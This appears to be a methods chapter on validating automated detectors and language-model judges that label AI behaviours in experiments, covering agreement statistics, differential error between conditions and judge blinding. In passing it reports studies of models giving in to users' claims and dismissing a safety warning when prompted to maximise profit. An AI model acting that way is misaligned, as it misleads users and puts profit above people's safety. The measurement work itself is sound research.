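*Gwet's AC1* has the same formula as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes-or-no label, chance agreement is 2 × m × (1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' shares of positive labels. This term is at most 50% and falls towards zero as one label becomes dominant, whereas kappa's chance term rises towards 100%. AC1 therefore stays high when agreement is high and the behaviour is rare.

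Statisticians disagree about whether AC1 is an improvement on kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises the dispute. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less than kappa from sample to sample, and they recommend it for small samples with skewed labels. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is not a corrected version of kappa, because it estimates something different.

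The objection matters when checking a detector. In the table above, the detector that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 of a detector that finds nine cases in ten. Zhang and Coston's judge, which missed every inaccuracy, would have an AC1 of 0.97. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator chose the same label throughout. The paper attributes this to skewed labels and cites AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may have been right every time, but someone who had stopped reading the posts would produce the same labels, and AC1 can't distinguish the two.

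Some papers add PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports it beside percent agreement and AC1, and omits kappa because the labels are skewed. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement.

*Weighted kappa* is for ordered scales, where a disagreement between 2 and 3 is less serious than one between 0 and 3. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by its size. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of one step counts 1, two steps 4 and three steps 9. This weighting can hide errors that matter if a study later turns the scale into a yes-or-no label. If a score of 2 or more counts as showing the behaviour, a disagreement between 1 and 2 changes the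 label but barely lowers weighted kappa.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or equivalently (J + 1) / 2. It doesn't vary with the base rate, and a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. It doesn't show whether the detector's errors are mostly missed cases or false alarms. It also requires treating one set of labels as the reference, and when the sample contains only a few true cases, sensitivity, which is half of the average, is estimated from those few cases.

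*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) reports several of these statistics for the same labels. The two authors and two judges scored 4,134 chatbot replies from 0 to 3 for how far reassurance had displaced practical help, and an average score of 2 or more counted as displacement. Weighted kappa between the two authors was 0.76. On the yes-or-no label, their AC1 was 0.90, which suggests that they were nearly interchangeable, but their balanced accuracy was 0.82, which corresponds to a Youden's index of about 0.65. If one author is the reference and error rates are the same in both conditions, the other author's labels would show only about 65% of the effect. For the judge GPT-4.1, compared with the authors' average, the figure would be about 53%.

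### Agreement between humans as a comparison

A kappa of 0.65 between a detector and a human is more impressive if two humans reach only 0.68 than if they reach 0.95. Researchers therefore also measure how well humans agree with each other on the same responses. Ariel and Laban recruited two outside raters for 191 replies. On displacement, the raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other, but their average scores reached only 0.49 with the average scores of the two judges. Since the raters applied the scale fairly consistently, its vagueness can't account for most of their disagreement with the judges.

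A detector can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although many papers call human agreement a ceiling. Suppose the behaviour occurs in half of the responses and two raters are each right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree with each other 74.5% of the time, because both make errors. A perfect detector agrees with each of them 85% of the time, and with the majority of three such raters 94% of the time. In Ariel and Laban's data, the outside raters' average agreed with the authors' scores slightly better (0.82) than the outside raters agreed with each other, probably because averaging reduces individual raters' noise.

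Researchers should measure detector agreement and human agreement against the same kind of label. A detector's agreement with a majority label will often be higher than the agreement between two individual raters, even if the detector is no better than either of them. A detector may also exceed human agreement by reproducing a mistake that most raters share.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with humans into a formal test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It works for other detectors too:

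1. At least three people and the detector label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the detector, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. The detector's *advantage probability* is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as that person does. The person's advantage probability is the reverse, and ties count for both.
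4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the detector's probability is higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels, and the recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects the p-values for multiple testing.
6. The detector passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

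Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Almost every model passed on four of the datasets, but none passed on two others when given instructions without examples.

These results depend heavily on the allowance, ε. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended values are most lenient where the humans are experts, because experts cost the most. That makes sense for deciding whom to pay for labels, but the cost of an expert doesn't affect how much error is acceptable when measuring an effect.

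A more serious problem is that a detector can pass the test without ever flagging a rare behaviour. Suppose three experts label 100 responses, agree on all of them, and find the behaviour in 10. A detector that never flags anything ties with each expert on 90 responses and loses on the other 10. Its advantage probability is 0.90 against each expert's 1.00, a shortfall of 0.10, well within the allowance of 0.2. The t statistic is −3.3 for every expert, so the detector beats all three and passes, although any study using it would measure an effect of zero.

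Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in their own data. Human raters gave the top score 89% of the time when judging the factual consistency of summaries. Only Mistral-v3 passed, and its scores were similarly lopsided. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, and a study of a rare behaviour should use this weighted version.

A newer variant, *AltRA-Test* (2026), doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one human label with the model's. The model passes if the sets that include its label agree about as well as the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the real settings tested.

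### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test can't show that a detector and a human are interchangeable, because it may miss a real difference when the sample is small. An *equivalence test* instead assumes that the difference is larger than some margin and measures the evidence against that assumption. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and conclude equivalence only if both are significant.

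*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a group of human raters. It replaced each rater in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement statistic that allows any number of raters and missing labels. It based the margin on the difference in alpha between two separate groups of humans. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) and failed on judging whether political statements were true (p = 0.155).

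Neither result is strong evidence about the model. The humans' own alpha was only 0.199 for films and 0.098 for political statements, so it is easy to agree with them as well as they agree with each other. The groups also contained 19 and 43 raters, and He and colleagues show that replacing one rater has less effect in a larger group. On the political statements, replacing a rater with random labels lowered alpha from 0.098 to 0.090, well inside the margin of 0.034, and the random labels came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model did. The test also treats each resampled dataset as a new observation, so drawing more resamples can lower the p-value and make a result look more certain. It would be better to check whether an interval for the difference in alpha lies inside the margin.

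Passing any of these tests shows that the detector labels about as well as one of these raters, on these items, within the chosen allowance. If the raters label poorly, passing doesn't show that the detector labels well. The detector may also perform very differently on other items. Among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. A detector can also pass on items pooled from all conditions without labelling like a human in each one. For a claim about an effect, researchers can set the margin on the effect itself, for example by testing whether the effects measured with the detector and with human raters differ by less than 3 percentage points.

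### Intervals, sample size and thresholds

Kappa is an estimate, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. For the 100 abstention labels, kappa is 0.66, and the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.81. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 220 responses, and narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 870. Rarer behaviours need more responses, and for the hypothetical detector at a base rate of 10%, plus or minus 0.1 takes about 440.

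Zhang and Coston report a kappa of 0.911, with an interval of 0.862 to 0.955, based on 216 responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.38 for hedging, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.40, based on 10,000 turns. The second interval is narrow because the sample is large, but the agreement is still only fair.

Papers often compare kappa with fixed thresholds. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, researchers usually call values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. The labels aren't consistent, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues call a kappa of 0.70 "substantial". The interval for the abstention labels extends below 0.6 and above 0.8, so a different sample of 100 could put the same detector in any of these categories.

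Zhang and Coston required their judge to reach a kappa of at least 0.8, and it did so on all 20 combinations they first tested. On the newer models, its kappa fell below 0.8 on several measures, but they kept it after examining the label counts and the disagreements. Keeping it was reasonable for their main measure, whether the code used a suitable procedure, because the judge agreed with the author on 104 of 105 responses, with a kappa of 0.95. Examining the disagreements was also more informative than applying the threshold.

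No threshold for kappa can support a claim about an effect. At a base rate of 1%, the hypothetical detector preserves 85% of the effect even though its kappa is only 0.25. Across both conditions of the hypothetical study, its kappa is 0.82, and it would be the same if all 80 false positives fell in the control condition, which would badly distort the effect. Researchers should therefore publish the effect measured with each set of labels, along with the four confusion counts for each condition, from which readers can calculate every statistic for yes-or-no labels described here.

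## When the detector errs more in one condition than another

Equal error rates in both conditions only shrink the measured effect. *Differential error*, where a detector's sensitivity or specificity differs between conditions, can reverse the effect or make one appear where none exists. Accuracy, F1 and kappa are little help in detecting this, because researchers usually calculate them on responses pooled from all conditions.

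### The signed-error identity

Within a single condition, each false positive raises the detected rate and each false negative lowers it. The *signed error* is the detector's rate minus the reference rate in that condition:

signed error = (false positives − false negatives) / responses

If the reference rate is p, this is the same as

signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p

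The detected rate in each condition is the reference rate plus the signed error. Subtracting the control condition from the treated one therefore gives

detected effect − reference effect = signed error (treated) − signed error (control)

The identity is exact, whatever causes the errors. It also holds when the reference labels are imperfect, so with human labels as the reference, it gives the gap between the detector's effect and the human-rated one. Crayton derives it for comparisons between prompts and credits epidemiology with the idea. Irwin Bross wrote about misclassification in two-by-two tables in 1954, and Copeland and colleagues about the bias it causes in relative risks in 1977. Their problem has the same structure, with groups of people in place of prompts and a diagnostic test in place of the detector.

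The identity also accounts for the shrinkage in the measured effect when error rates are equal across conditions. In the hypothetical study with a true effect of 20 points, the control condition had 45 false positives and 10 false negatives in 1,000 responses, a signed error of +3.5 points. The treated condition had 35 false positives and 30 false negatives, a signed error of +0.5 points. The difference of −3 points reduced the measured effect to 17 points. The signed errors differed despite equal sensitivity and specificity because the base rates differed. A detector whose error rates differ between conditions can still measure the effect correctly if its signed errors are the same.

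### A nine-point effect from nothing

Suppose the treatment has no effect on the behaviour, which occurs in 10% of responses in both conditions, but changes the style of the responses in a way that causes more false positives. The detector's sensitivity is 0.90 in both conditions, but its specificity is 0.95 in the control condition and 0.85 in the treated one.

| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
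| Responses with the behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| True positives | 90 | 90 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
| Responses without the behaviour | 900 | 900 |
| False positives | 45 | 135 |
| True negatives | 855 | 765 |
| Flagged in total | 135 (13.5%) | 225 (22.5%) |
| Signed error | +3.5 points | +12.5 points |

The detector shows a 9-point effect where none exists. With a standard error of about 1.7 points, the effect would pass any ordinary significance test, and collecting more responses would only make it look more certain.

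The pooled statistics look respectable but don't reveal that the whole effect came from the detector. The detector labels 90% of the 2,000 responses correctly, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and kappa is about 0.59. The problem is obvious in the counts for each condition, because the treated condition has three times as many false positives among the same number of responses without the behaviour.

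### Distorting a real effect

Schultzberg gives a formula that separates the ordinary shrinkage from the extra distortion:

detected effect = J × true effect + (change in sensitivity) × p − (change in specificity) × (1 − p)

Here J is Youden's index in the control condition, p is the true rate in the treated condition, and each change is the treated value minus the control value. In the example above, the true effect is zero and specificity falls by 10 points, so the detected effect is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 points.

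The formula weights a change in sensitivity by p and a change in specificity by (1 − p), so researchers should worry most about a change in false positives when the behaviour is rare and about a change in missed cases when it is common. If sensitivity had fallen by 10 points instead of specificity, the detected effect would have been only −1 point, because 10% of the responses show the behaviour. The extra distortion can't exceed the larger of the two changes, so if neither sensitivity nor specificity changes by more than 3 points, it is at most 3 points.

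A three-point drop in sensitivity can still reverse a small effect. In Schultzberg's example, a new version of a product raises the share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, but its sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new one. The judge's baseline error rates shrink the measured gain to 0.85 × 2.0, or 1.7 points, and the drop in sensitivity then subtracts 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points. The company would see a decline of 0.25 points and might drop a real improvement.

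A more accurate detector can also distort an effect more than a less accurate one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom received a new antibiotic, and three automatic annotators that searched the patients' notes for a side effect. The drug's true logistic regression coefficient was 1.0, so it multiplied the odds of the side effect by about 2.7.

- The first annotator flipped 15% of all labels at random. It was right 85.0% of the time, and the estimated coefficient was 0.62.
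- The second missed 25% of the side effects among treated patients but only 1% among the others. It was right 93.6% of the time, and the estimate was 0.37.
- The third missed 3% among treated patients and 30% among the others. It was right 93.8% of the time, and the estimate was 1.43.

The last two annotators were almost equally accurate, but we would estimate that the drug multiplies the odds by 1.4 using one annotator's labels and by 4.2 using the other's. Both estimates were further from the truth than the one from the least accurate annotator's labels, although the third annotator's was only slightly further. Yang and Wang chose large differences in sensitivity, of 24 and 27 percentage points, so the simulation shows that accuracy is a poor guide to bias, but it doesn't show that biases of this size are common.

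They also re-scored the essays from a real trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. The programme's effect size on social studies writing was 0.44 when trained human raters scored the essays, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models did. Some of this shrinkage may come from random noise in the scores rather than from differential error. Effect sizes are usually measured in standard deviations, and noise increases the standard deviation, which makes the effect size smaller. However, noise doesn't easily explain the ordering of the models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) produced only a modest effect, and the largest effect came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

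### Why error rates differ between conditions

The most common reason is probably that the treatment also changes features of the text other than the behaviour. It may make responses longer, more formal or more apologetic, and a detector that relies on any of these features will make different mistakes in each condition. Crayton looked at the detector's three false positives under a prompt that told the model to assume the invented thing existed. In all three, the model had declined hypothetically or asked for context. The prompt had encouraged a kind of answer the detector handled badly. These cases are only an illustration, since there are just three and one person classified them after the fact.

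A larger example comes from an automatic judge that Crayton built for a task based on SYCON, a benchmark of how readily models give in to users over a conversation. The judge labelled whether the model accepted the user's claim. Of the acceptances identified by a language-model rater, it caught 170 of 246 (69%) under a prompt that asserted the claim, but only 65 of 183 (36%) under a neutral prompt. With 300 labels for each prompt, the rater's acceptance rate was 21 points higher under the asserting prompt. Crayton doesn't report this difference for the judge, but the published counts put it between 28 and 42 points. The judge therefore exaggerated the prompt's effect, even though it undercounted acceptances under both prompts.

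Length deserves attention because treatments often change it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of employees at Gap, a clothing retailer, who used an AI assistant to write an action plan. Pairs who had to follow a fixed procedure for working together wrote plans averaging 454 words, against 740 for the other pairs, and their plans scored 4.96 points lower out of 22. A language model scored the plans, and its scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.65). Adjusting for word count reduced the gap to 3.34 points.

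The adjustment doesn't prove that the grader was biased. More than half of the points were for identifying opportunities and risks, and a longer plan has room for more of them, so length may be part of the quality being measured. Human ratings are a better test. Eight raters, who knew neither the condition nor the model's scores, graded 96 documents, half of them from this task. The model scored the documents 4.9 points higher than the raters did on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between conditions for this task (p = 0.18). Farach and colleagues go too far in concluding that differential grading error did not distort the effect, because 48 documents probably can't rule out a bias of a point or two. It is more reassuring that the effect kept its direction under human scoring.

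In a hybrid detector, differential error can arise even if neither part of the detector becomes less accurate. The signed error in a condition is a weighted average:

signed error = share sent to the judge × judge's signed error + share left to the rules × rules' signed error

In Crayton's sample of 550 mostly difficult responses, the rules overcounted by 3.8 points (28 false positives and 17 false negatives in 286 responses), while the judge undercounted by 6.4 points (24 false positives and 41 false negatives in 264). If those figures held in the whole study, a prompt that sent an extra 20% of responses to the judge would lower the detected rate by about 2 points. They may not hold, because the sample was deliberately hard. Any study with a hybrid detector can still report the share of responses sent to the judge in each condition.

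### Blinding the detector

Information about the condition can also influence a language-model judge, much as it can a human rater. Many studies give the judge the full conversation, including the system prompt or the instruction that defines the condition. If "answer confidently" appears above a response, the judge may rate the response as more confident than it otherwise would.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of influence in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 fixed sentences, so no model's writing style could affect the ratings. The same ten models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. The researchers labelled each set sometimes as the judge's "own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen it.

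The note alone changed the average score by 0.43 points. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect on the scores or the size of the shift. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own in the note. Compared with their scores without a note, six judges raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered them for the others, while the other four judges' scores mostly moved in one direction.

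The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 and excitement scores by 0.21, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The shifts were small, and an authorship label differs from a prompt that defines a condition. Still, the experiment shows that judges' scores can change with information about a text's origin even when the text is identical. A study that compares models should therefore hide their names from the judge.

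It is safest to give the judge only the response and the rating guide. Some labels also require the question, because the judge can't tell whether an answer is false without knowing what the user asked. In that case, the researcher can show the same neutral version of the question in every condition and leave out the instruction that differs. The researcher also needs to handle wording in the response that reveals the condition the same way as for human raters.

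Researchers who have already used an unblinded judge can re-score the responses with the revealing material removed and compare the two effects. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) did this in a study of eight models that played a company's financial assistant and reviewed documents containing an ambiguous safety warning. When the models were prompted to maximise profitability, the share of responses that a panel of three language-model judges scored as dismissing the warning rose by 6.8 points. The judges had seen the models' written reasoning, which often discussed profit and could have revealed the condition. When all 3,600 responses were scored again with the reasoning hidden, the effect was 6.7 points.

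About 6% of the labels changed, or roughly 216 responses, but the effect survived because the changes were spread evenly across the two conditions. Across 72 combinations of model, document and condition, So also reports a correlation of 0.991 between the two sets of scores. This adds little evidence because some models and documents produce far more dismissals than others, so the correlation would be high even if the judges had a moderate bias towards one condition. The two effects, 6.8 and 6.7, are better evidence.

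This check covers only what the researcher removed. The final answers still included a rationale, which might mention profit, and the judges could make the same mistakes about the remaining text. The human audit by So can't settle the matter either, because its two annotators, though they agreed well with the panel (kappas of 0.71 and 0.81), read only 100 responses across three conditions. An effect calculated from their labels would have a standard error of about 10 points, which is larger than the effect itself.

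A researcher can also use Chae and colleagues' design to test directly whether the prompt affects a judge's labels. The judge labels each response twice, once with its real prompt and once with the prompt from the other condition. Since the response is the same, any systematic change in the labels must come from the prompt. Blinding the judge to the prompt removes that source of error, but it doesn't remove errors caused by differences in length or vocabulary between conditions, which only a comparison with independent labels can reveal.

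### Crayton's two audits

Crayton made that comparison for the study of invented cities, films and scientists, but used language models as the raters, with Mistral Large 3 as the main rater and MiniMax M3 as the second. No human rated the responses, so the results show only how far the effects found with the detector differ from those found with another model. Crayton hid the hypotheses and the detector's labels from both raters, but does not list the condition among the things hidden.

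The first audit covered 288 responses, 48 for each of the six prompts, including 8 from each model. The detector agreed with the main rater on 92.4% of them, and its pooled F1 was 0.916. The counts seem to vary by prompt.

| Prompt | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | False-positive rate | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
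| Soft cue | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence | 15 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

The false-positive rates ranged from 2.6% (1 error in 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 in 21), but these differences may be due to chance. A joint test of all six prompts gave p = 0.105, and the largest of the 15 pairwise differences had p = 0.157 after correction for multiple comparisons. The second rater also labelled 96 of these responses and agreed with the first on 94, but none of the 96 came from the Spontaneous prompt, where the detector appeared to do worst.

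The second audit tested the effects themselves. It used 300 combinations of a model and a question, 50 for each model, and each combination had a response to all four of these follow-up prompts:

- Neutral asked the model to reconsider.
- Certainty-only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge.
- Confidence did the same, and also stated that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging.
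- Existence × Directness told the model to assume that the thing existed and to answer directly.

Both raters labelled all 1,200 responses. The table gives the difference between two prompts in the percentage of responses that made an unsupported claim, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Detector | Main rater | Second rater | Detector minus main rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only − Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
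| Confidence − Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence − Existence × Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

Simply expressing confidence in the model raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the detector's labels, but by 2.3 points according to either rater's labels. The main rater's interval includes zero, so Crayton does not claim that the prompt increases unsupported claims. The prompt may still have an effect, since the interval extends to almost 8 points, but the detector overstated the increase relative to the main rater.

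In the second comparison, the effect has the same direction with every set of labels, but the size of the detector's error depends on the rater. The detector overstated the effect by 4.3 points relative to the main rater's labels but by only 0.6 relative to the second rater's. The two raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 labels, so even raters who agree closely can still lead to different estimates of the detector's error.

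The third comparison came out almost exactly right because the detector made nearly the same error in both conditions. In the counts behind the table, the detector flagged 119 of the 300 Neutral responses and the main rater flagged 120. The detector flagged more than the rater under the other three prompts: 147 against 127 for Certainty-only, 153 against 141 for Confidence, and 202 against 191 for Existence × Directness. It over-flagged Confidence by 4.0 points and Existence × Directness by 3.7, so the errors cancelled when Crayton subtracted one rate from the other. Neutral had no similar error to cancel the over-flagging, so the detector was adequate for the third comparison but misleading for another in the same study.

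Crayton also calculated how many of the main rater's labels would have to change to remove each effect. It would take 7 of the 600 labels in the first comparison, 21 in the second and 50 in the third. The raters disagreed about far more than 7 labels in 600, so the first effect is too fragile to report, whichever of the three sets of labels is used.

### Reporting and sizing the check

Publishing the four confusion counts for each condition lets readers calculate the signed errors and see whether false positives or missed cases distort the effect. If the detector is a hybrid, they also need the counts for each of its parts.

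The counts help to explain a distortion, but calculating the effect twice on the same responses, once from the detector's labels and once from the raters', gives more direct evidence of it. A separate audit predicts the gap between the two results only roughly. For the comparison of Confidence with Neutral, Crayton's 288-response audit pointed to an overstatement of 8.3 points, about twice the 4.3 found on the matched responses. Crayton also tried to correct the effect with the smaller audit, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. A sample of hard cases can even show an effect in the wrong direction. In one such sample, the difference between two prompts was −5 points by the main rater's labels, but it was +25 by the same rater's labels in the balanced audit.

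Researchers can use an interval for the gap between the two effects to run an equivalence test, and Crayton advises them to set the margin in advance. The third comparison would pass with a margin of 5 points but not with one of 3.

When researchers can't obtain enough independent labels, they can at least calculate how much differential error would overturn the result. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often users abandon a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request. A detector labelled the refusals, so its errors put conversations in the wrong condition. For the seven estimates that showed a significant loss of users, between 24% and 51% of the labelled refusals would have to be false before the sign changed, even if every user in those mislabelled conversations had left. This was at least twice the rate at which a second classifier rejected the refusal labels. The margin is somewhat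 optimistic, because Kireyev reran the full analysis for two of the models and found lower thresholds (17.6% instead of 31.5% for one). The two classifiers may also make the same mistakes, which their disagreement rate would not reveal.

The number of ratings should depend on the size of the distortion that the audit must detect. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 responses without the behaviour in each condition. About 57% of the responses in the 288-response audit lacked the behaviour, so this would require about 510 responses per prompt, more than ten times the 48 that Crayton used. Detecting a difference as large as the most extreme one in that audit takes only about 20 responses in each condition.

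For the gap between the two effects, the calculation is simple when the responses are independent random samples. Each condition contributes

(share of responses mislabelled − signed error²) / responses rated

and the standard error is the square root of the sum for the two conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the false 9-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to rate about 180 responses per condition. Detecting the shrinkage from 20 points to 17 would take about 1,040, and detecting the reversal in Schultzberg's example about 2,700. Matching the questions across conditions can reduce these numbers, because a detector that makes the same mistake on a question in both conditions adds nothing to the gap. An audit of a few hundred responses can therefore expose a large false effect, but it can't confirm that a detector measured a 2-point improvement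 correctly.

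## What a ratio of effects measures, and when detector error cancels

Studies often report a comparison as a ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. Whether detector error distorts the ratio depends on which two quantities the researcher divides.

| Ratio | How to calculate it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of rates | The rate in one condition divided by the rate in another | "The behaviour became three times as common" |
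| Ratio of effects | One effect divided by another, both measured with the same kind of label | "This prompt is twice as strong as that one" |
| Detector-to-human ratio | The effect by the detector's labels divided by the same effect by human labels on the same responses | "The detector recovers the effect that humans find" |

Published wording can leave it unclear whether a figure is a ratio or a difference. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI models affirm users' actions "49% more often" than people do. The 49 is probably a difference in percentage points, although the wording literally means a ratio of rates of 1.49. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced a chart from the study in which people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the eleven models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often. A ratio of 1.49 would put the models at about 58%, but even the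 lowest was at about 77%. A difference of 49 points would make the ratio of rates about 2.3.

### Equal errors distort a ratio of rates

In the hypothetical study, the true rate rises from 10% to 30%, a ratio of 3.0. The detected rates are 13.5% and 30.5%, a ratio of 2.26, because each includes the constant (1 − specificity), which doesn't cancel when one rate is divided by the other.

The distortion is worse for rare behaviours, because the constant is a larger part of each detected rate. A paper on counting medical events by matching records, *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation*, gives an example with sensitivity also at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95. True rates of 5% and 10% give an observed ratio of 1.46 instead of 2. If a behaviour tripled from 1% to 3%, a detector with these values would show a ratio of only 1.3.

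Correcting a ratio of rates is risky for the same reason. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which a questionnaire score above a cutoff counted as a success. The success rates were 48% on the drug and 14% on placebo, a ratio of 3.47. An earlier validation study had estimated the questionnaire's sensitivity at 0.97 and its specificity at 0.88. Correcting for misclassification cut the placebo rate to 2% and raised the ratio to 18.84, while the difference between the groups grew only from 34 to about 40 percentage points.

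That corrected ratio depends almost entirely on the exact specificity. Sensitivity cancels out, so the ratio depends only on each observed rate minus the false-positive rate. It would be about 10 with a specificity of 0.90 and about 39 with 0.87, while the corrected difference would stay between 39 and 41 points. A researcher who isn't sure of the specificity to within a point or two should report the difference.

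The ratio of rates is correct in one case, when the detector never flags a response wrongly and its sensitivity is the same in both conditions. The constant is then zero, although the difference still shrinks. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) describes this as a well-known result in epidemiology. In the hypothetical study, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and perfect specificity would give rates of 9% and 27%.

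Phrase lists sometimes have nearly perfect specificity, but their sensitivity may vary. The list that Feng and colleagues used to find admissions of failure produced no false positives in their human-labelled sample. Across the eight training runs of their bigger model, the highest rate of admissions was 10.5 times the lowest according to the phrase list, and about 6 times the lowest according to estimates calibrated by blind reading. These two ratios would be equal if the list had perfect specificity and the same sensitivity in every run. If the calibrated estimates are right, the list must have missed a larger share of admissions in some runs than in others.

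When error rates may differ between conditions, researchers can still put a lower limit on a ratio of rates. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) covers the case where the treatment does not reduce the behaviour. The true ratio is then at least the detected ratio divided by either the ratio of sensitivities or the ratio of false-positive rates (treated over untreated), whichever is larger. By this rule alone, a detected ratio of 2.26 is no longer evidence of an effect if the false-positive rate could have risen from 5% to 11.3%. The rule is conservative, because if the true rate were 10% in both conditions and sensitivity stayed at 0.90, the false-positive rate would have to reach about 24% to produce the detected rates.

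### Equal errors cancel in a ratio of effects

Suppose the treatment in the hypothetical study was a strongly worded prompt, and the researchers add a second, mildly worded prompt under which the true rate is 20%.

| | Control | Mild prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Detected rate | 13.5% | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| True effect | | 10 points | 20 points |
| Detected effect | | 8.5 points | 17 points |

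The strong prompt has twice the effect of the mild one by either measure. Each detected effect is J times the true effect, so J appears above and below the line and divides out:

(0.85 × 20) / (0.85 × 10) = 2.0

In general, detector error cancels only if the researchers use the same detector for the numerator and the denominator, and that detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in every condition that enters either effect, including the control. The researchers don't need to know J, and the base rates can differ. The two effects can come from separate experiments with separate controls, as long as the error rates are the same in all of them.

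J cancels from the expected ratio but still affects its precision, because a detector with a low J needs more responses to estimate either effect usefully. Collot and colleagues simulated a related problem, choosing one of three judges to rank five models by how often they misbehave. Each judge had the same error rates for every model. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy, and therefore the highest J, ranked the models best in 75% of 100,000 simulations, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy.

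The cancellation also applies only to effects measured as differences in rates. Many studies report logistic regression coefficients, which are differences in log odds, and equal errors don't multiply these by J. Yang and Wang's first simulated annotator, which flipped 15% of labels at random, had a J of 0.70, but the coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.62. In the hypothetical study, the ratio of the strong prompt's coefficient to the mild prompt's would be 1.66 by the true labels and 1.75 by the detector's. This error is small, but more data wouldn't remove it.

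### How the cancellation fails

Suppose the mild prompt makes responses more hesitant, and the detector's specificity falls to 0.90 under that prompt alone. The detected rate for the mild prompt rises from 22% to 26%, which raises its measured effect from 8.5 points to 12.5. The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.36, so the strong prompt now looks only about a third stronger than the mild one. Taking a ratio doesn't cancel this error because the extra false positives add 4 points to the mild prompt's effect rather than multiplying both effects by the same factor.

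An error confined to the control condition also changes the ratio, because adding the same number of points to both effects brings the ratio closer to 1. If specificity were 0.98 in the control condition and 0.95 under both prompts, the detected effects would be 19.7 and 11.2 points, a ratio of 1.76.

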